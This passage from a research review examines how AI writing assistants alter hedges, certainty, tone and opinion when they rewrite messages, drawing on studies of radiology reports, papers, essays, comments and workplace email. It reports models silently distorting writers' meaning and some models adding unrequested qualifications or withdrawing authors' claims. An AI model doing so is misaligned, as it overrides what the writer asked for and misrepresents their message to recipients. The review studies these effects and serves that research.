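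The chance to follow up is probably more important than either, and it has been tested the least. A client can ask, "How many people, exactly?", but the students who read about their hated poems couldn't ask anything. If the supplier writes a month before the deadline, one more email can clear up a misreading, but the same misreading is much more serious if the client's crew is flying in tomorrow. This is much of the reason to avoid hints when a matter is urgent. In the dot-memory experiment, distracted people were also somewhat worse at spotting tact, but applying that to emergencies is again an extrapolation.

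Unequal power gives people a reason to hint and also makes hints less reliable. Softened messages between ranks were misread in both the appraisal studies, where they went down the hierarchy, and the cockpit research, where they went up. But a first officer who risks annoying a captain is in a different position from an employee who risks her job by mentioning a rival offer. Telling junior people to speak plainly is good advice when silence could kill someone. These experiments give an assistant no grounds, however, for overruling the sender when only she stands to lose.

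## Comparisons of messages before and after AI editing

The negotiators, managers and pilots in those experiments chose their own words. When people use a writing assistant, a model chooses some of the words, and researchers can identify them by comparing the person's text with the version the model returns. Several teams did this in 2026, using radiology reports, research papers, student essays and online comments. They used very few emails, and most tested models that were small or already old, so their results apply only indirectly to a supplier who wants help with a message about phase two.

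### Certainty in science and medicine

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific sentences as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. A model judge then compared each rewrite with its original, without labels showing which was which.

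In one case, a radiologist wrote that some extra space behind the breastbone might be due to a chronic lung disease, among other possible causes. The paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, simply attributed the space to the disease.

This table gives the percentage of sentences in which the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
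|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Changes in certainty were most common in news rewriting, at around 75%, where a change of voice is part of the task. Two of the models adopted the style of science journalism, with openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", and dropped the hedges. The same judge found changed certainty in only 23.9% of news versions by human writers, although those writers may have had more information to draw on. The paraphrasing columns are a better guide to what happens when someone asks for an email to be "reworded", and those results are also concerning.

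Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology tasks, and did both about equally often in the science tasks. GPT-5.4 nano also did both about equally often in the science tasks, but in the radiology tasks it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

These are mostly the cheaper models in their families, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger ones. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted fewer news rewrites than Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%) but almost as many radiology paraphrases (27% against 29%). GPT-5.4 did no better on news than its nano version, and most of its changes went the other way, lowering certainty in 31% of the rewrites and raising it in 15%. On radiology, it raised certainty in 16% of the paraphrases and lowered it in about 3%.

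Longer medical texts show a more lopsided pattern. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave 1,200 clinical documents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote a handover summary for clinicians and a version for patients. When the models kept a finding, they turned it into a definite statement 38% to 45% of the time, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". They made a finding sound less certain only 1% to 2% of the time. They left out roughly half of the findings, and more in some of the patient versions.

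The figure of 38% to 45% includes more than lost hedges, because about a third of the phrases that Du and colleagues tracked were plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". But the imbalance is too large for the denials to fully explain it. The models could recognise hedges when asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified a phrase's level of certainty correctly 78% of the time in a direct test, yet it preserved that level in fewer than half of its rewrites. Instructing both teams' models to preserve uncertainty helped but didn't solve the problem.

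### Caution on request

Newer models can also make a writer sound *less* certain. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026), the most up-to-date of these comparisons, tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT, with instructions to make them hold up under peer review. The study then counted the qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph, such as a new sentence saying that the results don't establish some conclusion.

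In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors wrote 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, GPT-5.5 wrote 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Across all paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and withdrew about 8% of them, which the other models almost never did.

Some of these edits were good. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers and agreed that 18 were retractions. Both considered 13 of those justified and only one unnecessary. They rated the added qualifications less favorably. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, often because the author had already hedged the claim. Four other PhD students, who read either a polished paragraph or one revised to answer a reviewer's concerns, rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 for the polished versions and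 3.38 for the revised ones.

The extra caution depended on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the twelve models added unsupported qualifications. Asking the models to make the paragraph scientifically accurate was enough to produce them, and they were most common when the prompt mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise.

Something similar could happen in correspondence, though none of these studies tested it. "Polish this" might leave the supplier's level of caution unchanged, while "make sure the client can't hold any of this against us" is much closer to asking for text that will survive review. An assistant might respond to the second request by adding, "This should not be taken as confirmation of any change to the agreed date." That sentence looks protective, but it would alert a client who had missed the hint.

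Liao and colleagues' main measures would also fail to detect when a model deletes an author's own "may" while polishing, because they count only added qualifications and weakened claims.

### Student essays

In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 argumentative essays written in English by Chinese university students. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, and at least the first three are now well out of date. The original essays contained 8.0 hedges per 1,000 words. Gemini 1.5 halved this to 4.0, GPT-4o left it at about 7.9, and DeepSeek V3.2 raised it slightly to 8.7.

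Gemini also halved the number of boosters, which are words such as "must" and "undoubtedly" that strengthen a claim, so its essays expressed less conviction as well as less doubt. Such totals can hide changes, because a model that deleted ten hedges and added ten elsewhere would leave the total the same. One student wrote "I feel it is not advisable" for students to work part-time, and Qwen changed this to "I do not generally advise" it. "Generally" is also a hedge, but the revision sounds more like an expert's recommendation than a student's feeling.

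All four models cut words that involve the reader. "We", "you", "our" and similar pronouns fell from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6, and the students' rhetorical questions also became rarer. The prompt partly explains this, since it asked for the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", and the study did not compare it with a plainer request.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives increased by 40% to 87%. The essay that lost its "perhaps" came from the same study, which used essays on self-driving cars.

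The pilots' preferred way of correcting a captain suggests that removing a "we" from a delicate message matters. If an assistant changed the supplier's sentence to "The phase-two timeline may require review", the sentence would keep its hedge but no longer mention the supplier or the client.

Abdulhai and colleagues also represented each draft as a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and recorded how far and in which direction each revision moved it. When students revised their own essays, the points moved a short way in various directions. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku moved them further, and all in much the same direction. This happened even when the models were told to fix only the grammar, and even without the expert's feedback, which might have encouraged larger changes.

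According to Abdulhai and colleagues, the essays shifted towards supporting self-driving cars. Their examples include changed conclusions, but the measurement can't separate argument from style very well. If three models all make essays more formal, the points representing those essays will move together even if every student's opinion stays the same.

The same team ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who had the model produce much of the text were 69% more likely to end up with a neutral essay than those who wrote unaided. But participants with access chose how heavily to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may be more inclined to let it do the writing.

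### Tone and opinion

An assistant can keep a message's content and still change how angry or friendly the sender sounds. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave short texts to four small open models with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." People had already rated the originals for toxicity, politeness and other qualities. Chen and Chen trained a separate model to reproduce those ratings, then checked how well it could still do so from the polished versions. A result of 100% means that the model did as well with the polished versions as with the originals.

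| Model | Request | Words changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept | Irony signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Fix grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3 14B | Make more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 102% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fix grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 101% |
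| Llama 3.1 8B | Make more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 88% |

Much of the difference between the two models comes from how much they rewrote. Qwen3 14B edited lightly and did little damage until it was asked to make messages sound more professional. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, edited more heavily. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but loses the contempt. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any.

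Chen and Chen's politeness results matter more for correspondence because the data consist of requests. After Llama 3.1 8B edited the requests, the rudest fifth seemed much more polite (by 0.70 standard deviations) and the politest fifth slightly more polite (by 0.22), so the gap between them narrowed.

People use that gap to communicate. Suppose the client usually signs off with good wishes for the weekend, but replies to the supplier's message with "Noted. Please send revised dates." The client doesn't mention being annoyed but expects the supplier to notice. An assistant that added "Thanks so much for the update!" would remove the complaint the client meant to convey by being brief.

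Irony survived almost intact except in Llama's most drastic rewrites. This fits Grice's view that implied meanings usually survive a paraphrase, but the evidence is weak because the classifier only had to label each tweet as ironic or not, and the tweet's topic may often have been enough to tell.

AI polishing can also shift the opinion a text expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested subjects while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Eight were open models, some small, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna. Automatic classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). After the researchers excluded rewrites that switched sides, the remaining posts still shifted in consistent directions. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion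 fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained support, and atheism and the death penalty among those that lost it.

Losing a single hedge can change the opinion a message expresses. Tsirtsis and colleagues introduce the problem with an invented example in which a writer thinks that AI "might be a useful tool" for education, and the AI-edited post begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The writer still supports AI in the edited post, but sounds much more enthusiastic. One of the three prompts in the experiment asked for a "more engaging" post, which encourages this kind of change. Someone writing to a client about a delay is less likely to ask for an engaging message.

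### Repeated rewriting

A message may go through several rewrites before anyone acts on it. For example, a supplier might ask for a shorter version, then a friendlier one, before the client's assistant summarises the result. Belem and colleagues tested whether small changes add up by having each model paraphrase its own output five times.

Most of the change in the science sentences happened in the first pass, but the radiology sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain hardly changed. The effect accumulated but slowed down, since the total after five passes would have been 67% if each pass had affected a fifth of the remaining sentences. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the science ones,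 so the models had more to remove, though Belem and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this was the reason.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 relays using Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. For one experiment, they wrote ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly confident. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all were close to 4.4, as the tentative versions had become firmer and the confident ones milder.

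Another of their experiments followed 26 details in an invented news story about a library renovation. About nine survived, and most of the others were lost within the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges were among the first things lost, typically within a step or so. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could therefore become a plain prediction by the end of the chain, or disappear entirely.

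Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed a balanced passage about data privacy that set out three points of view. On average, fewer than one of the three was recognisable at the end, and only 59% of the final texts acknowledged that the choice involved a trade-off. This is a more extreme test than ordinary editing, because the instruction invites the model to leave things out and the text passes through 100 assistants. But the early loss of hedges matters for summaries, which normally go through one or two steps. Minutes of the meeting that produced "a pace that protects quality" could lose the engineers' reasons or the finance department's while still reading smoothly.

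When Liao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 polish academic paragraphs three times, the level of unsupported qualifications stayed about the same as in the originals. In another test, models wrote a critical review of each paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, the three GPT models in that test had withdrawn between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had withdrawn about 1%. By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length.

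### A pull towards the model's own style

The medical studies suggest that models remove vagueness, but that can't explain why GPT-6 Astra added caution or why the ten sweetener texts converged on a middle position. Perhaps each model has a usual level of certainty and courtesy, and moves whatever it edits towards that level. A hesitant text would then become firmer, an overconfident one milder, and a rude one more polite.

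Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of repeated rewrites are the best evidence of convergence, since the texts approached the same point from both sides. Single rewrites also show signs of it. In Belem and colleagues' science tasks, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences more certain and 20% to 50% of the most confident ones less certain. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a workplace game in which model rewrites moved people's emails towards the formal, sympathetic style of the models' own emails.

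Some movement towards the middle would appear even if the models had no bias. A sentence that is already as tentative as possible can only become firmer, and texts that score as extreme on an imperfect measure tend to score as less extreme when measured again. These effects could account for part of Belem and colleagues' pattern, but they can't explain why the spread shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 in the relay chains.

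The medical results fit this pattern less well. Du and colleagues' models almost never softened definite statements, though they had many to work with. In Belem and colleagues' radiology tasks, models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences, but all except Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also made about a fifth of the already confident *science* sentences more confident.

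A defender of the theory could answer that models usually write about medicine more definitely than radiologists do. That may be true, but if we infer a model's usual level of definiteness only from whether its edits make a text more or less definite, no result could count against the theory. Testing the theory requires measuring that level separately.

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for its own opinion on every subject and compared it with how the model had shifted other people's posts. The correlation was 0.41, so the models' stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. The models expressed a favourable view of atheism but still shifted posts against it. Courtesy may be part of the reason, because removing mockery of religion from a post probably makes it sound less committed to atheism, but this is a guess. Belem and colleagues made a similar comparison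 for scientific claims and found no meaningful relationship between what a model believed about a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

The defensive writing study is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model has one fixed level of caution. GPT-6 Astra added no unsupported caution when asked to polish the authors' paragraphs, but added more than any other model when asked to prepare them for review. GPT-5.4 mostly lowered certainty in news rewrites and mostly raised it in radiology paraphrases.

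The theory holds up better in a looser version, in which a model moves a text towards what it would usually write for that kind of request and document. This version is compatible with nearly all the evidence above, but it predicts less, because anyone applying it to emails would first have to find out how the model writes emails.

If the looser version is right, the supplier's sentence may be fairly safe. "We may need to look again at the timing" is moderately hedged and courteous, which is probably close to how a model would write to a client anyway. Unusual messages would be at greater risk, such as the client's chilly "Noted" and perhaps the analyst's 28-word apology for asking a director to check a schedule. There is little direct evidence about the apology, but Chen and Chen's politest requests became slightly more polite after polishing. This suggests that a model asked to polish,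 rather than to be concise, won't necessarily trim excessive courtesy.

### From radiology reports to emails

Radiologists use "may" to report how strong the evidence is, while suppliers use it to avoid an admission. A model can delete the word as easily in one case as in the other, so the medical studies are a fair warning about what can happen to an individual hedge. Their percentages won't transfer to other kinds of messages, since half of Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences were selected for containing a marker of uncertainty, and radiology has its own conventions for expressing doubt.

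Student essays provide less direct evidence about diplomatic indirectness. Their writers are supposed to take a position and defend it, so an editor who makes them sound more definite is often doing what a teacher would want. That reason doesn't apply to a soft refusal. The essays do help show whether models make only modest edits when asked to. The older models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested often didn't.

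Online comments are a poor match for a different reason. Most of the damage Chen and Chen found was to open hostility, which people who write delicate messages have usually removed themselves. In such messages, the difference between two levels of courtesy may depend on whether the writer used a first name or wrote "as discussed", and none of these studies measured differences that small.

Model age also limits the comparison. Only the study of academic writing tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and its measures were designed to detect added caution. These studies therefore don't show how often models of that generation remove a deliberate hedge from a private message. The older results may overstate the problem, although Belem and colleagues' results for larger models give no strong reason to expect that it has disappeared.

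All of the studies measure features of the text, such as hedges, tone or apparent certainty, but not whether the recipient can still work out the hint or the sender can still deny it. Suppose an assistant changes the supplier's sentence to "We may need to postpone phase two, and I'd welcome your thoughts." The new version is still hedged and just as friendly, and a judge comparing the two for certainty might well see no difference, but the supplier has now put the possibility of a delay in writing.

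## Experiments with people who write and receive AI-assisted messages

When a model deletes a "may", the sender can put it back before sending the message. The comparisons of texts before and after editing mostly left out this step, and they also left out recipients. Experiments with writers suggest that people make fewer such corrections than one might hope, at least when an assistant gives them a complete draft. There are fewer experiments with recipients, and they mostly measure friendliness or sincerity, which are only loosely related to whether a hint works.

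### Writing to a superior in Japan and the United States

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails each, in their own language, to an imaginary supervisor they had known for years. One email asked for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objected to the supervisor's plan to change how the team collected data, and one turned down a new project. Everyone wrote the first email unaided. For the second and third, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which was low-context for one email and high-context for the other, and then edit it, send it as it was or ignore it. The scenarios and the order of the drafts varied between participants.

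Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both drafts of the request for wedding leave, the low-context one from an English prompt and the high-context one from a Japanese prompt. Participants read that missing the wedding was "not an option". Both drafts asked for the leave directly, but the low-context draft also repeated this phrase to the supervisor almost word for word, which comes close to an ultimatum, while the high-context draft left it out and apologised five times.

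Sakai and colleagues measured style by counting markers of indirectness and mitigation. Markers of indirectness include hedges, understatement, rhetorical questions and refusals that don't explicitly say no. Markers of mitigation include apologies, thanks, polite request forms and phrases that make it easy for the recipient to decline. The score is the total number of markers per 100 words, and a higher score means a more high-context email.

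In the supplier's sentence, "We may need to look again at the timing of phase two, and I'd welcome your thoughts", a coder might count two markers, "may" and the invitation to comment. That is two markers in 17 words, or 11.8 per 100. If an assistant made the hint explicit by changing "look again at the timing of" to "postpone", the sentence would have 12 words and score 16.7, making it *more* high-context by this measure. The score is a reasonable guide to how much softening an email contains, but not to whether the assistant has kept a hint.

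Without AI, Japanese participants wrote in a significantly more high-context style than Americans. The difference came mainly from apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely". With the drafts, their styles changed as follows.

| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of the email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Low-context | −3.70 | 87% |
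| Japanese | High-context | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Low-context | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | High-context | +4.90 | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues emphasise that drafts had more influence when they clashed with the writer's culture. Much of this effect is to be expected if nearly everyone sends something close to the draft, because the people whose own style is furthest from it will then change the most. The researchers' statistical model is consistent with this. For two participants whose unaided emails differed by one marker per 100 words, it predicts that their AI-assisted emails would differ by only 0.07 markers per 100 words, other things being equal. Part of that convergence would have happened anyway, because each email had a different subject and a single email is a noisy sample of anyone's style.

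Excerpts from the data-collection scenario show how emails can differ between conditions. One Japanese participant, writing unaided, warned that the change to data collection "could reduce the consistency of the dataset" and that the client might question the results, then added that they had wanted to raise this promptly. The supervisor has to work out what the writer would like to happen. Another Japanese participant, who had the low-context draft, wrote that the change "will create inconsistencies among the data" and proposed two alternatives. Different people wrote these two emails, so they illustrate the two conditions rather than one person's change of style. An American with the high-context draft asked, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?", a sentence copied from the draft.

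Many participants were comfortable with either style. When asked afterwards which draft had felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese participants chose the high-context one and 19% the low-context one. Among Americans, 30% chose the low-context draft and 22% the high-context one, while 40% found both equally natural. This last group may not have noticed the extra apologies, or may have noticed and not minded, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

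The shifts are probably larger than an ordinary assistant would cause. For each type of email, Sakai and colleagues generated drafts for three scenarios and kept the one with the widest gap between its most and least high-context drafts. One bilingual coder counted the markers, working from English translations of the Japanese emails and checking them against the originals. Software looked for inconsistent coding, but nobody else recounted the emails. Participants also knew that no supervisor would read their emails, so they had little reason to spend time rewording an adequate draft.

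The analysis also excludes people who didn't click the button both times. 96.6% of the Japanese participants clicked it both times, but only 64% of the Americans did. One American who never used it explained, "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters." The results may therefore leave out the writers who take the most care over a delicate message.

### Shorter suggestions

An assistant that offers a few words at a time leaves more of the writing to the user. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote four short texts in English, some of them with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. When participants wrote with AI, suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. That is roughly half the share in Sakai and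 colleagues' experiment, although the tasks and models differed and one team counted characters while the other counted words.

Even so, the suggestions made the two groups harder to tell apart. When participants wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, a classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 82.9% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Always guessing "India" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so the classifier did only slightly better than that. Only 65 people wrote the email with AI, so the exact figure is unreliable.

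Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups across all four tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI moved Indian writing towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, though both effects were small. The stock phrase "finds you well" was among the most common suggestions for the email.

Suggestions may also change how writers see the person they are writing to. The master's thesis *Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (Zhang, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 52 people tended to copy whichever type of politeness the AI suggested. Non-native English speakers copied it more than native speakers, partly because they relied more on the AI. When the suggestions were more deferential, writers tended to see their relationship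 with the recipient as more distant.

In Brown and Levinson's formula, social distance affects politeness, but in this experiment politeness also affected how distant people seemed. An analyst who keeps accepting deferential openings for her emails to the director might come to see the director as more remote and write more stiffly the next time, though this is speculation because the experiment doesn't show that the impression lasts.

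### What people reject in sensitive drafts

People complain about AI drafts when a message matters to them. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use four AI writing tools on sensitive emails, such as ones asking for a raise, negotiating author order on a paper or ending a collaboration. The participants chose tasks that felt relevant to them and thought aloud as they worked.

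One participant always replaced the assistant's "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting. Another consistently cut long explanations to make the email more direct. Seven of the eight found ready-made tone categories too rigid or not expressive enough. One of them wanted frustration, sadness and an apology to appear in different parts of the same email. The tools offered few options between regenerating the whole draft and changing single words.

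Participants found it just as hard to say what they wanted in the first place. Some wrote long prompts that still left out important details. One described the recipient as a "best friend" without explaining their history, and the draft had the wrong tone. Others typed "polite" or "casual" and realized when they read the draft that they had meant something more specific. Participants often knew that a draft felt wrong before they could say why.

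Simply asking users what they want may not be enough. A supplier may struggle to answer "How direct do you want to be about the delay?" but know at once which of two finished sentences they would rather send. More specific questions may also help. Yao and colleagues built a tool that prompts users to consider things like their relationship with the recipient and the risks of the message. In a test with 16 people, drafts made this way averaged 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot interface. The test examined writers' experience, so it doesn't show whether recipients would have understood the emails better.

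These complaints seem to conflict with the behavior of the employees who kept around 90% of a draft. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues recruited people who pay attention to tone and let them pick situations they cared about. Effort also matters. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to restore their personal style, which brought the drafts measurably closer to their own unaided writing. But their sense of what was authentic didn't match the measurements, and they were satisfied with drafts that still differed from their normal writing. A sender's feeling that a draft sounds like them is therefore weak evidence that the assistant hasn't changed anything important.

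### Recipients who don't know about the AI

Recipients of an AI-assisted email can react to its wording or to knowing that AI helped write it. A participant quoted in *Understanding Perceptions of AI-Mediated Email Writing* (2022) said they would think "this is a good email" if the message just arrived in their inbox, but if someone told them that AI had written it, "I would not be happy about it".

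*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026) reports experiments on wording alone. In the first two, 1,532 people in the UK imagined haggling with a repair shop over a bicycle and wrote the shop one sentence about its offers so far. An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a good impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer. Some of the advice came from an AI system that had classified the tone of the message and recommended a change. The rest was generic and not based on what the person had written. Just under half of the writers chose to revise their sentence, and they rewrote it themselves.

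In the third experiment, 408 other people played the role of the repair shop. Each read ten of the messages, without learning that an assistant had been involved, and rated them on scales from 1 to 9.

| Advice to the writer | What the recipient rated | Original message | Revised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly (AI) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound friendly (generic) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.75 | 4.67 |
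| Sound assertive (AI) | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Sound assertive (generic) | Would make concessions | 5.16 | 4.19 |

Friendlier revisions had the promised effect, but assertive ones made recipients less willing to concede. Hagedorn and colleagues had expected assertive revisions to win more concessions, since earlier research found that anger can do so in negotiations. They suggest that recipients may have found the tone inappropriate, or had no reason to worry about losing the deal because the negotiation was imaginary. The result fits the eBay disputes, in which giving orders and expressing negative emotions were associated with fewer settlements.

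A client who asks an assistant for a "firmer" reply to the supplier could therefore end up with less. The experiment tested tone, not explicitness, so it gives no reason to be vague about dates. It also doesn't show whether friendliness wins concessions, because the main analysis of the friendlier revisions covered only their tone and the impression they made.

The largest test with real emails, *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), followed 121 employees at six companies for three weeks. In random order, the employees wrote unaided, had GPT-5 rewrite their emails in a playful tone, and had it rewrite them in a professional tone. Across 16,880 emails, the playful rewrites were slightly more positive in emotional tone than unaided emails, and the professional ones slightly less positive. Neither directly changed how often recipients opened or answered the emails,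 or how quickly they replied.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik nevertheless conclude that AI editing influences recipients through emotional tone. When the same person's emails were more positive, recipients were more likely to open them, and the odds of a reply were 3.32 times as high. Playful editing raised positivity by only 0.068. If both figures use the same scale and the odds ratio is for a one-point increase, editing would raise a 50% chance of a reply to about 52%, a difference that would be easy to miss.

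A simpler explanation for the link with positivity is also available, which is that people probably write more warmly to colleagues who would have opened and answered the email anyway. More positive emails were more likely to be opened, even though recipients normally see only the subject line and perhaps a preview before opening an email. The experiment randomised the rewriting but not the positivity of each message, so it can't rule out this explanation.

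Reply rates are also a crude measure of success for a delicate message. If the client answers the supplier with "Noted", that counts as a reply even if the client hasn't understood that phase two will be late.

### Recipients who know about it

Telling recipients that AI helped write a message has clearer effects, at least on what they think of a boss. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 American professionals about an email congratulating a team on meeting its goals. The supposed writer was either the participant or their supervisor, and the AI's help ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*).

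The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used little AI, compared with 40–52% when the supervisor had used it heavily. The share who found the supervisor's message professional fell from 95% to 69–73%. Participants did not rate heavily assisted messages as less effective, and they judged their own use of AI more leniently than their supervisor's.

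The survey doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowing about the AI, because participants evaluated different versions of the message as well as different descriptions of how it was written. Some of the change may come from the wording. According to the university's summary, employees can often detect AI-written text, but the survey is poor evidence for that because participants were told how much AI was used.

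In their earlier study, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon showed 887 working adults AI-generated messages and separately varied whether they disclosed the source. Participants generally viewed the messages favourably in every condition. The two studies are compatible if people can think well of an email but less well of the person who had AI write it. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?*, a European Union research summary, cites another study in which colleagues had less trust in people who disclosed using AI at work than in people who didn't disclose it.

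Congratulations don't threaten anyone's face, so these percentages won't carry over to refusals and complaints. But some participants took heavy use of AI as a sign that the manager didn't care enough to write personally, and that reason is relevant to those messages too. Recipients may likewise give an apology less credit if they think the sender only typed "make this nicer".

AI assistance may also make hints less effective, because someone who reads a hint, like the reader of Grice's reference letter, assumes that the writer chose the words deliberately. In Cardon and Coman's survey, 93% of participants agreed that a supervisor who had used little AI was the author of the email. Only 25% agreed when the AI had done most of the writing and the prompt wasn't visible. A client who believes that a model wrote "we may need to look again at the timing" has less reason to read anything into "may",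 because models add such words for many reasons. The supplier would find the hint easier to deny, but the client would be less likely to take it. This is a prediction from Grice's theory that none of these studies tested.

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have tested whether a deliberately ambiguous message still serves its sender's purpose after an AI assistant rewrites it. The closest one involves machine translation. In *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication* (Lim, Cosley and Fussell, 2022), native English speakers read six emails making requests. Native English speakers had written two of them. Bilingual Chinese speakers had written the other four, two in English and two in Chinese that were then machine-translated.

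Readers rated each email on twelve aspects of the sender's social intention, including politeness and boldness. They judged these intentions less accurately in the machine-translated emails than in those that Chinese speakers had written in English, and they thought less of the translated emails and their senders. Lim and colleagues illustrate how such misreadings can arise with a friendly Chinese invitation that, translated literally, tells the recipient to come and eat "or I will get mad at you". The reader recognizes the dinner invitation but may mistake its friendliness for rudeness.

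In this experiment, telling some readers about the sender's language background improved their opinion of both the emails and the senders. Knowing how a message was produced can evidently help the sender when it excuses clumsy wording, although it hurt the managers who had no such excuse.

Lim and colleagues compared what senders intended with what recipients understood, which is also the right comparison for studying ambiguity. But the translation software in their study predates current language models, and a polite request is easier to convey than a hint that the sender may later want to deny. A hint can fail either because the recipient misses it or because it is too clear to deny.

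A direct test could use the supplier's message. Researchers would give suppliers a delay to hide or hint at, and something to lose by admitting it. Half of the clients would receive each supplier's own message, and the other half would receive a version that an assistant had been asked to improve. The researchers would ask the clients whether they expected a delay and whether they thought the supplier had admitted to one, and would record how many extra weeks the clients allowed.

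The rewritten messages might well do better. Suppliers whose hints were too subtle would benefit from an assistant that stated the delay plainly, especially if clients rewarded the early warning. Others, who had been trying to keep room to negotiate, would lose it. The average could obscure both effects, so the researchers would need to ask each supplier beforehand what they wanted the message to achieve.

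A similar experiment could also use real correspondence. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik's trial shows that companies will let researchers randomise the tone of work emails, although employees may be reluctant to share emails that are deliberately vague.

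## Tests of whether models recognise implied meaning and tact

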